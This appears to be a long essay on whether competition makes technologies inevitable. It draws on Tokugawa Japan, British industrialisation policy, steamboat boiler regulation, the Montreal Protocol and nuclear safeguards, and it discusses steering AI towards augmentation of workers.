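Dafoe's example of a society that resisted competitive pressure is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed it for about 250 years. They kept most foreigners out and preserved a feudal order with the samurai at the top. Japan had firearms when their rule began, but Dafoe says the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until the country had lost the technology. This overstates the loss, since Japanese gunsmiths went on making matchlocks in smaller numbers, but Japan's weapons did fall far behind Europe's.

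In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived in Japan with steamships that could move against the wind. He demanded that the country open itself to trade, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return with more ships. Fifteen years of internal conflict followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, which restored the emperor as head of state. The new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry, and within several decades Japan was itself a great power.

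Japan's case supports Dafoe's mechanism, since foreign warships ended a policy that had suited the country's rulers. It also shows that a society can hold out for a long time when competition is weak. The policy lasted around two centuries, longer than most governments need any policy to last. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, remarked that Japan had this freedom because it was an island, and would have had much less on the Asian steppe.

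Competition did not determine what Japan would do once it could no longer stay closed. China had already faced Western force in the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, and its rulers responded differently, with very different economic results. Historians warn against explanations that rely on weapons alone. *Guns and Government* (2017), a comparison of Europe and Japan, suggests that the determinist account of gunpowder has been popular partly because it is simple, while the alternatives are messy and involve many causes.

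Dafoe leaves more room for choice than Barnett and colleagues do. He thinks military competition has declined a great deal, which loosens the limits on how societies can live. He also thinks people should take particular care at the start of a large infrastructure investment, before lock-in sets in.

Dafoe's other hope is differential technological development, bringing a safer or protective technology forward relative to a dangerous one. His example is the seatbelt, which engineers could have invented before the car. But he doubts that this is often easy. Somebody has to find two workable paths, predict which will have better consequences, and choose work that others would not have done anyway. Researchers worried about AI safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Dafoe suggests that without them companies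 might have developed something similar about two years later, because they needed it to make a usable product. He still considers safety research worthwhile, especially on problems that today's products give companies little reason to solve, such as future systems that hide their aims.

### Restraint, chance and coordination

Human reproductive cloning is the most obvious example of a technology that people could develop but have not. Barnett and colleagues call it an apparently genuine counterexample, but say that it has been feasible for only about one generation and that its competitive benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive. The formula gives a similar timescale. If a generation is 25 years and the odds of adoption grew by 50 per cent in each, cloning would take about 280 years to spread from 1 per cent of families to half. A few decades of restraint therefore cannot show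 whether competition would eventually lead people to adopt it.

But the same reply makes their claim hard to test. Drago objects that they seem to judge a technology's advantage by whether people developed it, so no evidence could count against the claim. They could answer him by estimating the advantage beforehand and then checking whether restraint lasted. Cloning would still be a difficult case for them, because copies of exceptional scientists might be extremely valuable to a country, although it would have to wait for them to grow up. Even nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues choose as the true test, have spread to far fewer countries than could build them.

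Restraint is also easier where a substitute exists, and governments can help create one. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. This is evidence against a fixed order of invention, because the subsidies changed which source of power became cheap and when. It does not show whether anyone can find a substitute for general-purpose AI.

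Other critics of inevitability point to small events with large effects. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. A different decision might have led to a nuclear war. This is a strong objection to the claim that the course of civilisation is already fixed. It is less relevant to whether technologies arrive, because Petrov's decision concerned the use of weapons that both sides already had.

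Chance also weakens Dafoe's mechanism among states. Jonathan Bendor and Jacob Shapiro, of Stanford and Princeton, argue that chance events influence the international system more than other areas of policy because of lasting differences between war and those areas, including the dominance of tightly integrated militaries. If the side with the better technology has a 0.6 probability of winning any one contest, and a single war decides the outcome, the other side has a 40 per cent chance of survival. Over 101 contests, it would win a majority only about 2 per cent of the time. Great powers fight far less often than firms compete for customers, so a technological advantage wins less reliably among them, even though nobody can tax it away.

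Small accidents change the long run only if later events don't correct them. Dafoe points out that Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war economic path within about a decade of the Second World War, and he suspects that people exaggerate how far early choices fix later technology. An economy can recover this way if its skills and institutions survive, but a nuclear war might have destroyed both.

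Coordination would be a more complete answer to Barnett and colleagues, because it could remove the competitive pressure instead of slowing its effects. In a hypothetical example, two countries would both be safer without a certain weapon, but each would gain 10 by building it in secret. If the other country finds out, the cheat loses 40 through retaliation. If the probability of discovery is d, cheating yields 10 − 40d on average, so an agreement not to build the weapon holds when d is above one quarter. Neither country has to become less selfish, and the restraint can last as long as inspections keep d above that level.

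An international agreement to ban a technology would show that its adoption was not inevitable, whereas a ban by one country would only delay it. But countries may not learn to cooperate quickly enough. Institutions that take fifty years to build could be in time if the odds of adoption grow by 5 per cent a year, but would be far too late if those odds grow by 50 per cent a year.

Part of the pressure also comes from expectations. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the disagreement over whether AI will transform society is more about how people read the history of technology than about the technology itself. They also argue that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to move first. A government that expects its rivals to race will race too, which confirms the rivals' expectations, much as planners fulfil their own forecasts in Collingridge's hedging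 circle.

### Steering the direction of AI

A more modest argument takes AI's continued improvement as given and concerns what kind of AI people will build. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, want more research on augmentation, meaning AI that makes people better at their work, and less on automation, meaning AI that does the work without them. They accept automation in some cases but think researchers give it too much attention, partly because of economic incentives and partly because of the culture of computer science. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) similarly argues that AI patents overwhelmingly concern replacing tasks because the rewards go mainly to cutting costs.

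Unger and Narayanan first propose "white box" agents, AI systems that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so a person can intervene. They ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed and that AI models had learned to produce only finished programs, without readable code. Programmers could not have inspected or corrected the work, and the models would have replaced them instead of helping them. In reality, public archives of code recorded the steps of software development, and AI companies could train models on them. Lawyers and doctors have no comparable archives, so Unger and Narayanan want developers to create the equivalent. They also want agents that respond fast enough to hold a conversation, because a worker who waits twenty minutes for each answer is delegating the task.

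But records of how people work can also be used to train a system to replace them, and Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records for automation. Augmentation may also be a stage on the way to automation. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) describes how AI assistance spreads quickly at first because organisations do not have to change their routines. A teacher might first use AI to draft a lesson plan, and in the next stage hand over most of the planning.

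Barnett and colleagues think that automation will win because a person is a bottleneck. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. The argument is strongest where the customer wants only the result and can easily check it. It is weaker where a person has to answer for a decision or the customer wants to deal with a human.

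Economists study this kind of choice as directed technical change. The idea is that firms research whatever promises the most profit, so wages, taxes and subsidies affect what they invent as well as how much. Research in one direction can also make further research in that direction cheaper, so a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect.

Suppose a developer can build one of two systems. The automating system would be worth $14 million to its owners and cost workers $3 million in wages. The assisting system would be worth $10 million to its owners and cost workers nothing. Without intervention, the developer automates, and a subsidy for the assisting system would have to exceed $4 million to change that. Whether the subsidy is a good idea depends on how easily the government can compensate workers. If it can move money at no cost, automation is better, because the owners can pay the workers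 their $3 million and still keep $11 million. If each dollar that reaches workers costs the owners $1.50, compensation costs $4.5 million and leaves the owners $9.5 million, less than they would have from the assisting system. The assisting system becomes the better choice once the cost per dollar passes about $1.33.

The economic model in *Steering Technological Progress* leads to the same conclusion in general form: steering is more desirable when a country's safety net is less efficient. An innovation is better for workers if it makes their labour more useful. It also matters how much labour goes into the goods concerned and how well paid the affected workers are. If technology reduces the value of labour, the case for steering at first grows stronger. Past a critical point it weakens, because technology that assists workers has few wages left to protect, and redistribution becomes the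 better policy.

When the subsidy ends, competition again affects which system the developer chooses. If research raises the value of the assisting system by 20 per cent a year while the value of the automating one stays the same, the assisting system will be worth $14.4 million after two years, and the developer will choose it without a subsidy. But if foreign firms also improve automation by 20 per cent a year, the gap grows from $4 million to almost $5.8 million over the same period, and the subsidy has to grow with it. Drago hopes that assisting systems will improve faster because they have more individual customers, and so more chances to learn from them. Part of his case was that autonomous agents still performed poorly in 2025, but this advantage for assisting systems shrinks as agents improve. He also expects the opportunity to close if automation takes away too many people's wages,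 since they could no longer pay for the tools that might keep them in work.

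## Britain's industrialisation and the tools its government tried

Nobody in Britain chose industrialisation, and no minister planned it. From about 1760, inventors and mill-owners mechanised cotton spinning and then weaving, and steam engines spread from mines to factories, ships and railways. Parliament responded with tools it already knew, such as export bans, criminal penalties and inspection. It used each for a limited purpose, such as preventing the export of a machine to France or stopping children from working in mills at night. Industrialisation could therefore continue whether or not a tool achieved its purpose.

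### Bans on exporting workers and machines

British governments tried for more than a century to keep industrial techniques at home. An Act of 1718 (the date in Jeremy 1977, *Damming the Flood*; other historians give 1719) forbade skilled workers to emigrate to rival countries and punished anyone who enticed them. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, the main worry at first was the loss of iron founders and watchmakers. As textile machinery improved, Parliament widened its bans on exporting tools and machines, with Acts on textiles in 1774, 1781 and 1782. In 1785 and 1786 it added equipment for metalworking, paper, glass, pottery and leather. It let artisans leave freely from 1824 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843.

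Enforcement depended mainly on customs officers at the ports. Samuel Mearbeck, who took his cutlery tools to Boston, had to explain to American officials how he had left England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line from a satirical poem, which said roughly that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's research, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machines at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

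Insurance made the ban work more like a tax. If an insurer charged £200 to cover a £1,000 machine, a French mill-owner would pay 20 per cent more than a British one, but would still buy it if he expected it to earn him more than £1,200.

After 1824 the policy also contradicted itself, because a mechanic could legally go to France and build a machine that his employer could not legally send there. In June 1825 a speaker in the House of Commons said he saw no reason to treat machinery differently from labour, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, but he would not propose repeal while manufacturers were so alarmed. A year later, according to Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, another member described a Manchester workshop where 150 men made power looms that it could not export. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, the mathematician Charles Babbage wrote that the ban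 sacrificed the makers of machines to other manufacturers. Jeremy concludes that the controls became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce, despite the ingenuity of the officials who ran them.

The bans failed to stop rivals from getting British workers and machines. France went on acquiring both through the eighteenth century, according to Routledge's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*. William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter, left illegally and took the new methods to the Continent, according to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*. Foreign governments helped such people. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) describes how France and the early United States smuggled blueprints and machines and hired British engineers.

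It is harder to establish whether the bans delayed Britain's rivals. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade kept British goods out of some parts of the French Empire better than others. Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity, although Britain's ban on exporting machinery applied to all of them. Access to machines therefore cannot have been the only obstacle to mechanisation, and competition from British goods was evidently a serious one.

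The bans may still have delayed Britain's rivals, but the evidence supports at most a delay of unknown length in particular trades. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy found that market forces, technical constraints and deliberate efforts to help or hinder the transfer determined when Philadelphia's entrepreneurs acquired British techniques. Foreign firms that bought machines often needed experienced engineers too, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. American firms then had to adapt British technology to their own resources, as Rosenbloom (2025) shows in *The Industrial Revolution in the United States*. The ban on emigration at least targeted the scarcer input, skilled workers, until machine tools and drawings made individual craftsmen less important. But many British industrialists thought the policy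 encouraged foreigners to develop their own industries.

### The frame-breakers and the handloom weavers

The Luddites, named after a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811. They attacked stocking frames, a technology more than two centuries old. The knitters objected to employers who used the frames to make cheap, inferior stockings, hired untrained workers and cut rates of pay. In Yorkshire, croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked a newer technology, the shearing frames that were replacing them.

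Parliament responded with the Frame-Breaking Act of 1812, which made destroying a stocking or lace frame a capital crime. The maximum penalty had been fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The government also sent some 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men for murder, robbery and an attack on a mill, which were all capital crimes before the Act. Machine-breaking subsided that year but returned in 1814 and 1816.

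Repression protected the machines, and they spread quickly. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) reports that the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then more than a third of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work.

The handloom weavers mostly petitioned. They worked at home for merchants who supplied the yarn and paid by the piece. Mechanised spinning had made yarn plentiful, so for a time weavers were scarce and well paid. But almost anyone could learn to weave plain cotton in a few weeks, and many newcomers joined the trade. A cotton weaver could earn more than 20 shillings a week around 1805 but only about six by the early 1830s. Prices also fell, but by much less.

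The weavers wanted a legal minimum rate. In 1808 a minimum-wage bill met such hostility in the Commons that its sponsor withdrew it. In 1811 a committee responded to further petitions by saying that Parliament could not interfere with people's freedom to sell their time and labour. Glasgow's weavers then used an older law that let magistrates fix wages, and in 1812 they won a ruling in their favour. Employers ignored it, the weavers went on strike, and the courts imprisoned their leaders. Parliament abolished the magistrates' power the following year. It rejected another wage bill in 1835, and in 1841 a royal commission advised weavers to find other work and keep their children out of the trade.

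### The Factory Acts

A mill was easier to regulate than a weaver's cottage because it had an owner, an address and a fixed working day. Even so, Parliament needed three attempts to write a law that mill-owners could not simply ignore.

| Act | Whom it protected | Main rules | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | 12 hours a day, no night work | Unpaid visitors appointed by magistrates |
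| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | No work under age 9; 12 hours a day up to 16 | Magistrates, when somebody complained |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most textile mills | No work under 9; 9 hours a day under 13; 12 hours up to 18 | Four paid inspectors |
| 1844 | The same, and women | 6½ hours a day under 13; 12 hours for women; guards on machinery | Paid inspectors |
| 1847 | Women, and young people aged 13 to 18 | 10 hours a day | Paid inspectors |

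The 1802 Act failed partly because the visitors appointed to inspect mills were unpaid local men who seldom went. It also limited hours only for apprentices, a group that was disappearing. Early mills stood beside remote rivers, and their owners took in poor children whom parishes sent as apprentices. Once steam power allowed owners to build in towns, they could hire children who lived with their parents and legally work them beyond the Act's limit.

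Parliament corrected that mistake in 1819 by covering every child in a cotton mill, but it left out the paid inspectors that reformers had wanted. A worker or parent had to risk losing a job by complaining to magistrates, who might be mill-owners or their friends. By 1825 the MP John Cam Hobhouse could point to only two prosecutions.

The inspectors of 1833 could enter any working mill without waiting for a complaint, question people on oath and impose fines. Four men could not watch more than 3,000 mills closely, even with assistants, but they reported regularly to the home secretary, so Parliament began to learn how owners evaded the law. One difficulty was verifying children's ages, because England had no civil registration of births until 1837. A surgeon certified a child's age from appearance, and parents who needed the wages had reason to lie.

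The number of children under thirteen in the mills' returns fell sharply between 1835 and 1838, though some of that fall must reflect false ages. The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that new technology and rising incomes were already reducing child labour, and that the Act sped up the decline.

Parliament drew on what the inspectors had learned when it passed the 1844 Act. The Act let children work either the morning or the afternoon, which was easier to check than nine hours spread across a day. It also lowered the minimum age to eight. Bartrip points out that its safety rules mainly concerned the fencing of machinery in textile factories and left out boilers. When a boiler killed people at Johnstone in Scotland in 1851, the factory inspector could only report that the accident lay outside his authority.

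The 1847 Act indirectly shortened the day for many men, because their work depended on the women and young people beside them. Some owners responded with relays, staggering shifts so that the mill ran longer and inspectors couldn't tell who had worked ten hours. Judges upheld the practice in 1850. Parliament then fixed common hours for women and young people, but added half an hour to their weekdays, and brought children within the same hours in 1853. Owners kept finding ways round the rules, and the main advantage of a permanent inspectorate was that salaried inspectors with a right of entry noticed and told Parliament.

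### Steamboat boilers in the United States

American steamboats put passengers close to high-pressure boilers, and Congress tried twice to make them safer. States had acted first. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but each law covered only travel within its own state and achieved almost nothing, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In April 1838 the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed a national law that year.

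Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain why the law was weak. It required two boiler inspections a year but gave the inspectors no standard to apply. Boat-owners paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, which was his only income under the law, so he had little reason to find fault. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

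The second law, which the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852, denied papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat also needed a safety valve in a locked case, where the crew could not tamper with it.

The table gives averages of the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues report for the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

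| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44.5 | 238 |
| 1833–37 | 22.5 | 221 |
| 1839–43, after the first law | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1848–52 | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–57, after the second law | 2.4 | 19 |

Explosions halved after the 1838 law, but the rate had already halved over the previous decade with no federal law. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend, for the age of the boats and for crowding, they found no measurable effect from the 1838 law and a large one from the 1852 law. They also tested for a break in other years, and found no effect in 1848 or 1850 and weaker effects in 1854 and 1856 than in 1852.

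Langlois and colleagues' projection of the earlier trend, combined with their mileage figures, implies about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, but only 47 occurred. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. If the projection is right, the law improved safety sooner than better engineering alone would have, and saved many lives in the meantime. Langlois and colleagues accept that something else may have changed at the same time.

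Part of the earlier improvement came from better equipment, such as a pump that kept water flowing to the boiler while a boat was docked. Government research may also have helped. In the 1830s the Treasury paid Philadelphia's Franklin Institute to find out why boilers burst, and its team blew some up in a quarry. Few boatmen saw the results until 1849, when the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of long extracts. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the regulations.

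Boiler rules did little about other dangers on steamers. Scientific American attributed 308 of the 487 deaths on steamers in 1860 to collisions. British factory boilers, meanwhile, had no state inspection. Bartrip gives the number of people they killed as 209 in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records and more engines explain part of the increase, but he found that deaths rose faster than engine horsepower.

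### Wages and output

Rules for mills and boilers did not determine how the gains from industrialisation were shared. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (pay adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 per cent. He named this lag after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

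Allen explains both periods with one mechanism. New technology increased the demand for capital, so the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of their profits, but this took decades to supply as much capital as the technology could use. Once it had, wages rose along with output. Other economists blame the earlier lag in wages on wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen thinks these may have been incidental, because his model reproduces the pattern without them.

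People now use this history to argue for programmes to cushion workers. *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* (Riso, 2026) credits labour laws, public education and social insurance with spreading the gains. Allen's dates support this only in part. Wages were keeping up with output by the 1860s, before England made schooling compulsory in 1880 or Britain introduced national insurance in 1911. The Factory Acts came early enough, but they limited hours and did not set pay.

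*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) disputes the size of the pause. Crafts calculates that Allen's method should have shown output per worker growing by 39 per cent, and that Allen's own price index puts wage growth at 18 per cent. His larger objection concerns labour's share of national income. Adjusting wages for the cost of living shows what workers can buy, but to find labour's share, economists need to compare wages with the prices of what the country produces. These two sets of prices diverged as exports such as cotton cloth became cheaper. If a wage stays the same while output prices fall by 20 per cent and the cost of living by 5 per cent, the wage rises by 25 per cent relative to output prices but buys the worker only about 5 per cent more.

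With this correction, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860. Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4 per cent. Crafts agrees that profits took a growing share of income, but finds that the increase came out of landowners' rents. Two other sets of estimates put real wage growth between 1780 and 1840 at 35 and 46.5 per cent, though neither Allen nor Crafts prefers the more optimistic figures they discuss.

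Crafts's correction weakens the claim that owners took workers' share of income, but living standards still improved very slowly. On his figures, real wages rose by 11.6 per cent in the fifty years to 1820, and output per worker by only 15.9 per cent. He considers this a good result, because in earlier centuries such rapid population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter.

### Polanyi on the rate of change

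An average wage also hides the losses of people like the handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed while others' rose. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued for helping such people even when nobody can save their trade, because slowing a change can be useful even if the change eventually prevails. His example was enclosure, in which English landlords fenced off shared fields, often to graze sheep. Tudor and early Stuart governments resisted enclosure without stopping it, but Polanyi argued that they slowed it enough for many displaced people to find another living. In his view, the damage depended on how fast the change came compared with how fast people could adjust, and a government might control the pace of a change even if it could not alter the direction.

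The last stage of the weavers' decline fits his argument. About 240,000 people wove cotton by hand in 1830 and about 43,000 in 1850, a fall of roughly 8 per cent a year. If 3 per cent of weavers had died or retired each year and nobody had replaced them, the trade would have taken 56 years to shrink that far instead of 20, but no weaver would have had to leave it in mid-career.

The earlier stage fits much less well. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, yet weavers' earnings had already fallen by more than half, mostly because newcomers had crowded into the trade. Slowing the spread of machines would not have kept them out. Limits on entry might have, but Parliament repealed the national apprenticeship rules in 1814.

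The minimum rate that the weavers asked for would have raised the pay of those who kept their work, but it would also have given employers a reason to buy power looms sooner. Protecting pay and slowing the spread of power looms were separate targets, and by Tinbergen's rule they needed separate policy tools. Some weavers also asked for a tax on power looms. Britain exported much of its cloth, so foreign competition would have limited how high the minimum rate or the tax could go.

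Parliament could instead have let the machines spread and compensated the weavers. In 1833 it voted £20 million to compensate slave-owners for the abolition of slavery in most of the British Empire. The same sum divided among 240,000 weavers would have come to £83 each, more than five years' earnings at six shillings a week.

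## Treaties that control a material: ozone-depleting chemicals and fissile material

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to give up a group of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Richer countries paid poorer ones to take part, whereas Parliament never paid the handloom weavers to give up their trade. The protocol is probably the best example of the product view working on a world scale. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has a more mixed record. Both treaties depend on counting a material that is hard to make in secret.

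### How the Montreal Protocol works

The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet sunlight that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into this layer and break it down. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had settled what caused the loss.

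The treaty at first covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used to put out fires. Richer countries had to freeze their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from 1989, then reduce it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. Developing countries that used little had ten more years. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials can calculate it from factory and customs records without measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators. It also weights each chemical by how much it damages the ozone layer. A tonne of CFC-113 counts as 0.8 of a tonne of CFC-11, so a country could replace 100 tonnes of CFC-11 with 125 tonnes of CFC-113 and stay within its limit.

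These cuts were too small to repair the ozone layer, and the members soon deepened them. In London in 1990 they agreed that richer countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The treaty's rules made this easy because members can vote to speed up the cuts for a chemical it already covers, and the new schedule binds all of them, including any that voted against it. They have to ratify an amendment only to add a new chemical. In Collingridge's terms, the negotiators had kept the control cost low, so they could start with modest cuts and correct them as they learned more.

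Trade rules gave countries a reason to join. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later bans covered CFC exports to those countries and imports from them of products containing the gases, such as refrigerators. Suppose staying outside saves a country $50 million a year, and selling refrigerators abroad earns it $200 million a year. If treaty members stop buying its refrigerators, the country gains by joining once members account for more than a quarter of those sales. Each new member makes it costlier for the rest to stay out. The competitive pressure that Dafoe describes as normally pushing countries to adopt a technology therefore pushed them to abandon one.

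Since 1990 a Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries the extra costs of complying, such as re-equipping a refrigerator factory for a new gas. Expert panels advise the members on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries concerned, who know which uses still lack a good alternative. In July 2026 the members were still discussing a halon used in civil aviation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

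The members do not always follow the panels' advice. The technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. Nearly half of that sum was left over from earlier years. The previous three-year sum was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, nevertheless calls the new sum adequate.

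### The recovery of the ozone layer

The members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies remained in place. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

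One year's ozone hole can't show whether the treaty is working, because the weather changes its size so much. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to unusually strong and persistent winds around Antarctica. At its widest it covered 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

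The treaty's definition of production also leaves out feedstock, the chemicals that factories turn into other products. Scientists had assumed that about 0.5 per cent of feedstock escaped into the air. Reimann and colleagues (2026) put the usual figure at 3.6 per cent, and found that factories were making and using more feedstock each year. At that rate of leakage, ozone would return to its 1980 level in 2073 instead of 2066, according to MIT. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reports that the treaty's members postponed a decision on feedstock in November 2025.

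Air sampling lets members check emissions without relying on what factories report. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

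A similar discrepancy now exists for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product. In November 2026 the members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or further tools against illegal trade.

### Why these chemicals were easier to control than most

Negotiators could find the producers of CFCs because a small number of chemical companies made the world's supply. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986, and it had reason to expect it could sell the replacements.

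Some replacements already existed. The United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers had switched to other propellants. For refrigerators, companies had promising candidates but little reason to develop them while CFCs were cheaper. The treaty's schedule created a market for these candidates, so the availability of substitutes was partly a result of the treaty.

Consumers lost very little, so few voters had reason to resist. A refrigerator with a different gas, for example, still keeps food cold. Carbon emissions are harder to control because fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy.

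The switch also created a new problem, because many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits countries to cut HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047. World production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all members have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Correcting the mistake took decades, but the members already had the necessary records, fund and contacts with producers.

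### The Baruch Plan

Nuclear energy was harder to control because the same plants can make fuel for a power station or for a bomb. In March 1946 an American group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. This would have simplified inspection, because any nationally run plant of this kind would have been a violation in itself, and inspectors would not have had to work out what each government intended to do with the output.

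Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and it insisted on keeping its veto.

The order of steps in each plan left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm in return for inspections that did not yet exist. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could veto any further step in the Security Council. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

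A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and he had little reason to trust an authority in which the Americans and their allies would have had most of the votes. The historian Waqar Zaidi compares the plan with earlier proposals to put aviation under international control, which also failed. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay on Zaidi's book and two others, points out that more modest oversight of civil aviation and atomic energy came later.

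### How inspectors account for fissile material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, asked for much less than Baruch had. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any, and in return they kept the right to civil nuclear energy. They also had to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency to ensure they do not divert civil material to weapons.

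The checks concentrate on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, because it is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. A country first gives the agency a list of its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it, and inspectors verify both. Each plant then records what enters and leaves, and the government sends these records to the agency. Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storerooms, so that they don't have to measure everything again at each visit. About once a year the operator measures all the material on site, and the inspectors compare the result with the records:

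material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should now hold 110. If the inspectors find 107, they have to explain the missing 3 kilograms. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. If a country breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report the breach to the UN Security Council.

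Accounting becomes less reliable as plants get larger. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such a plant have to rely more on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

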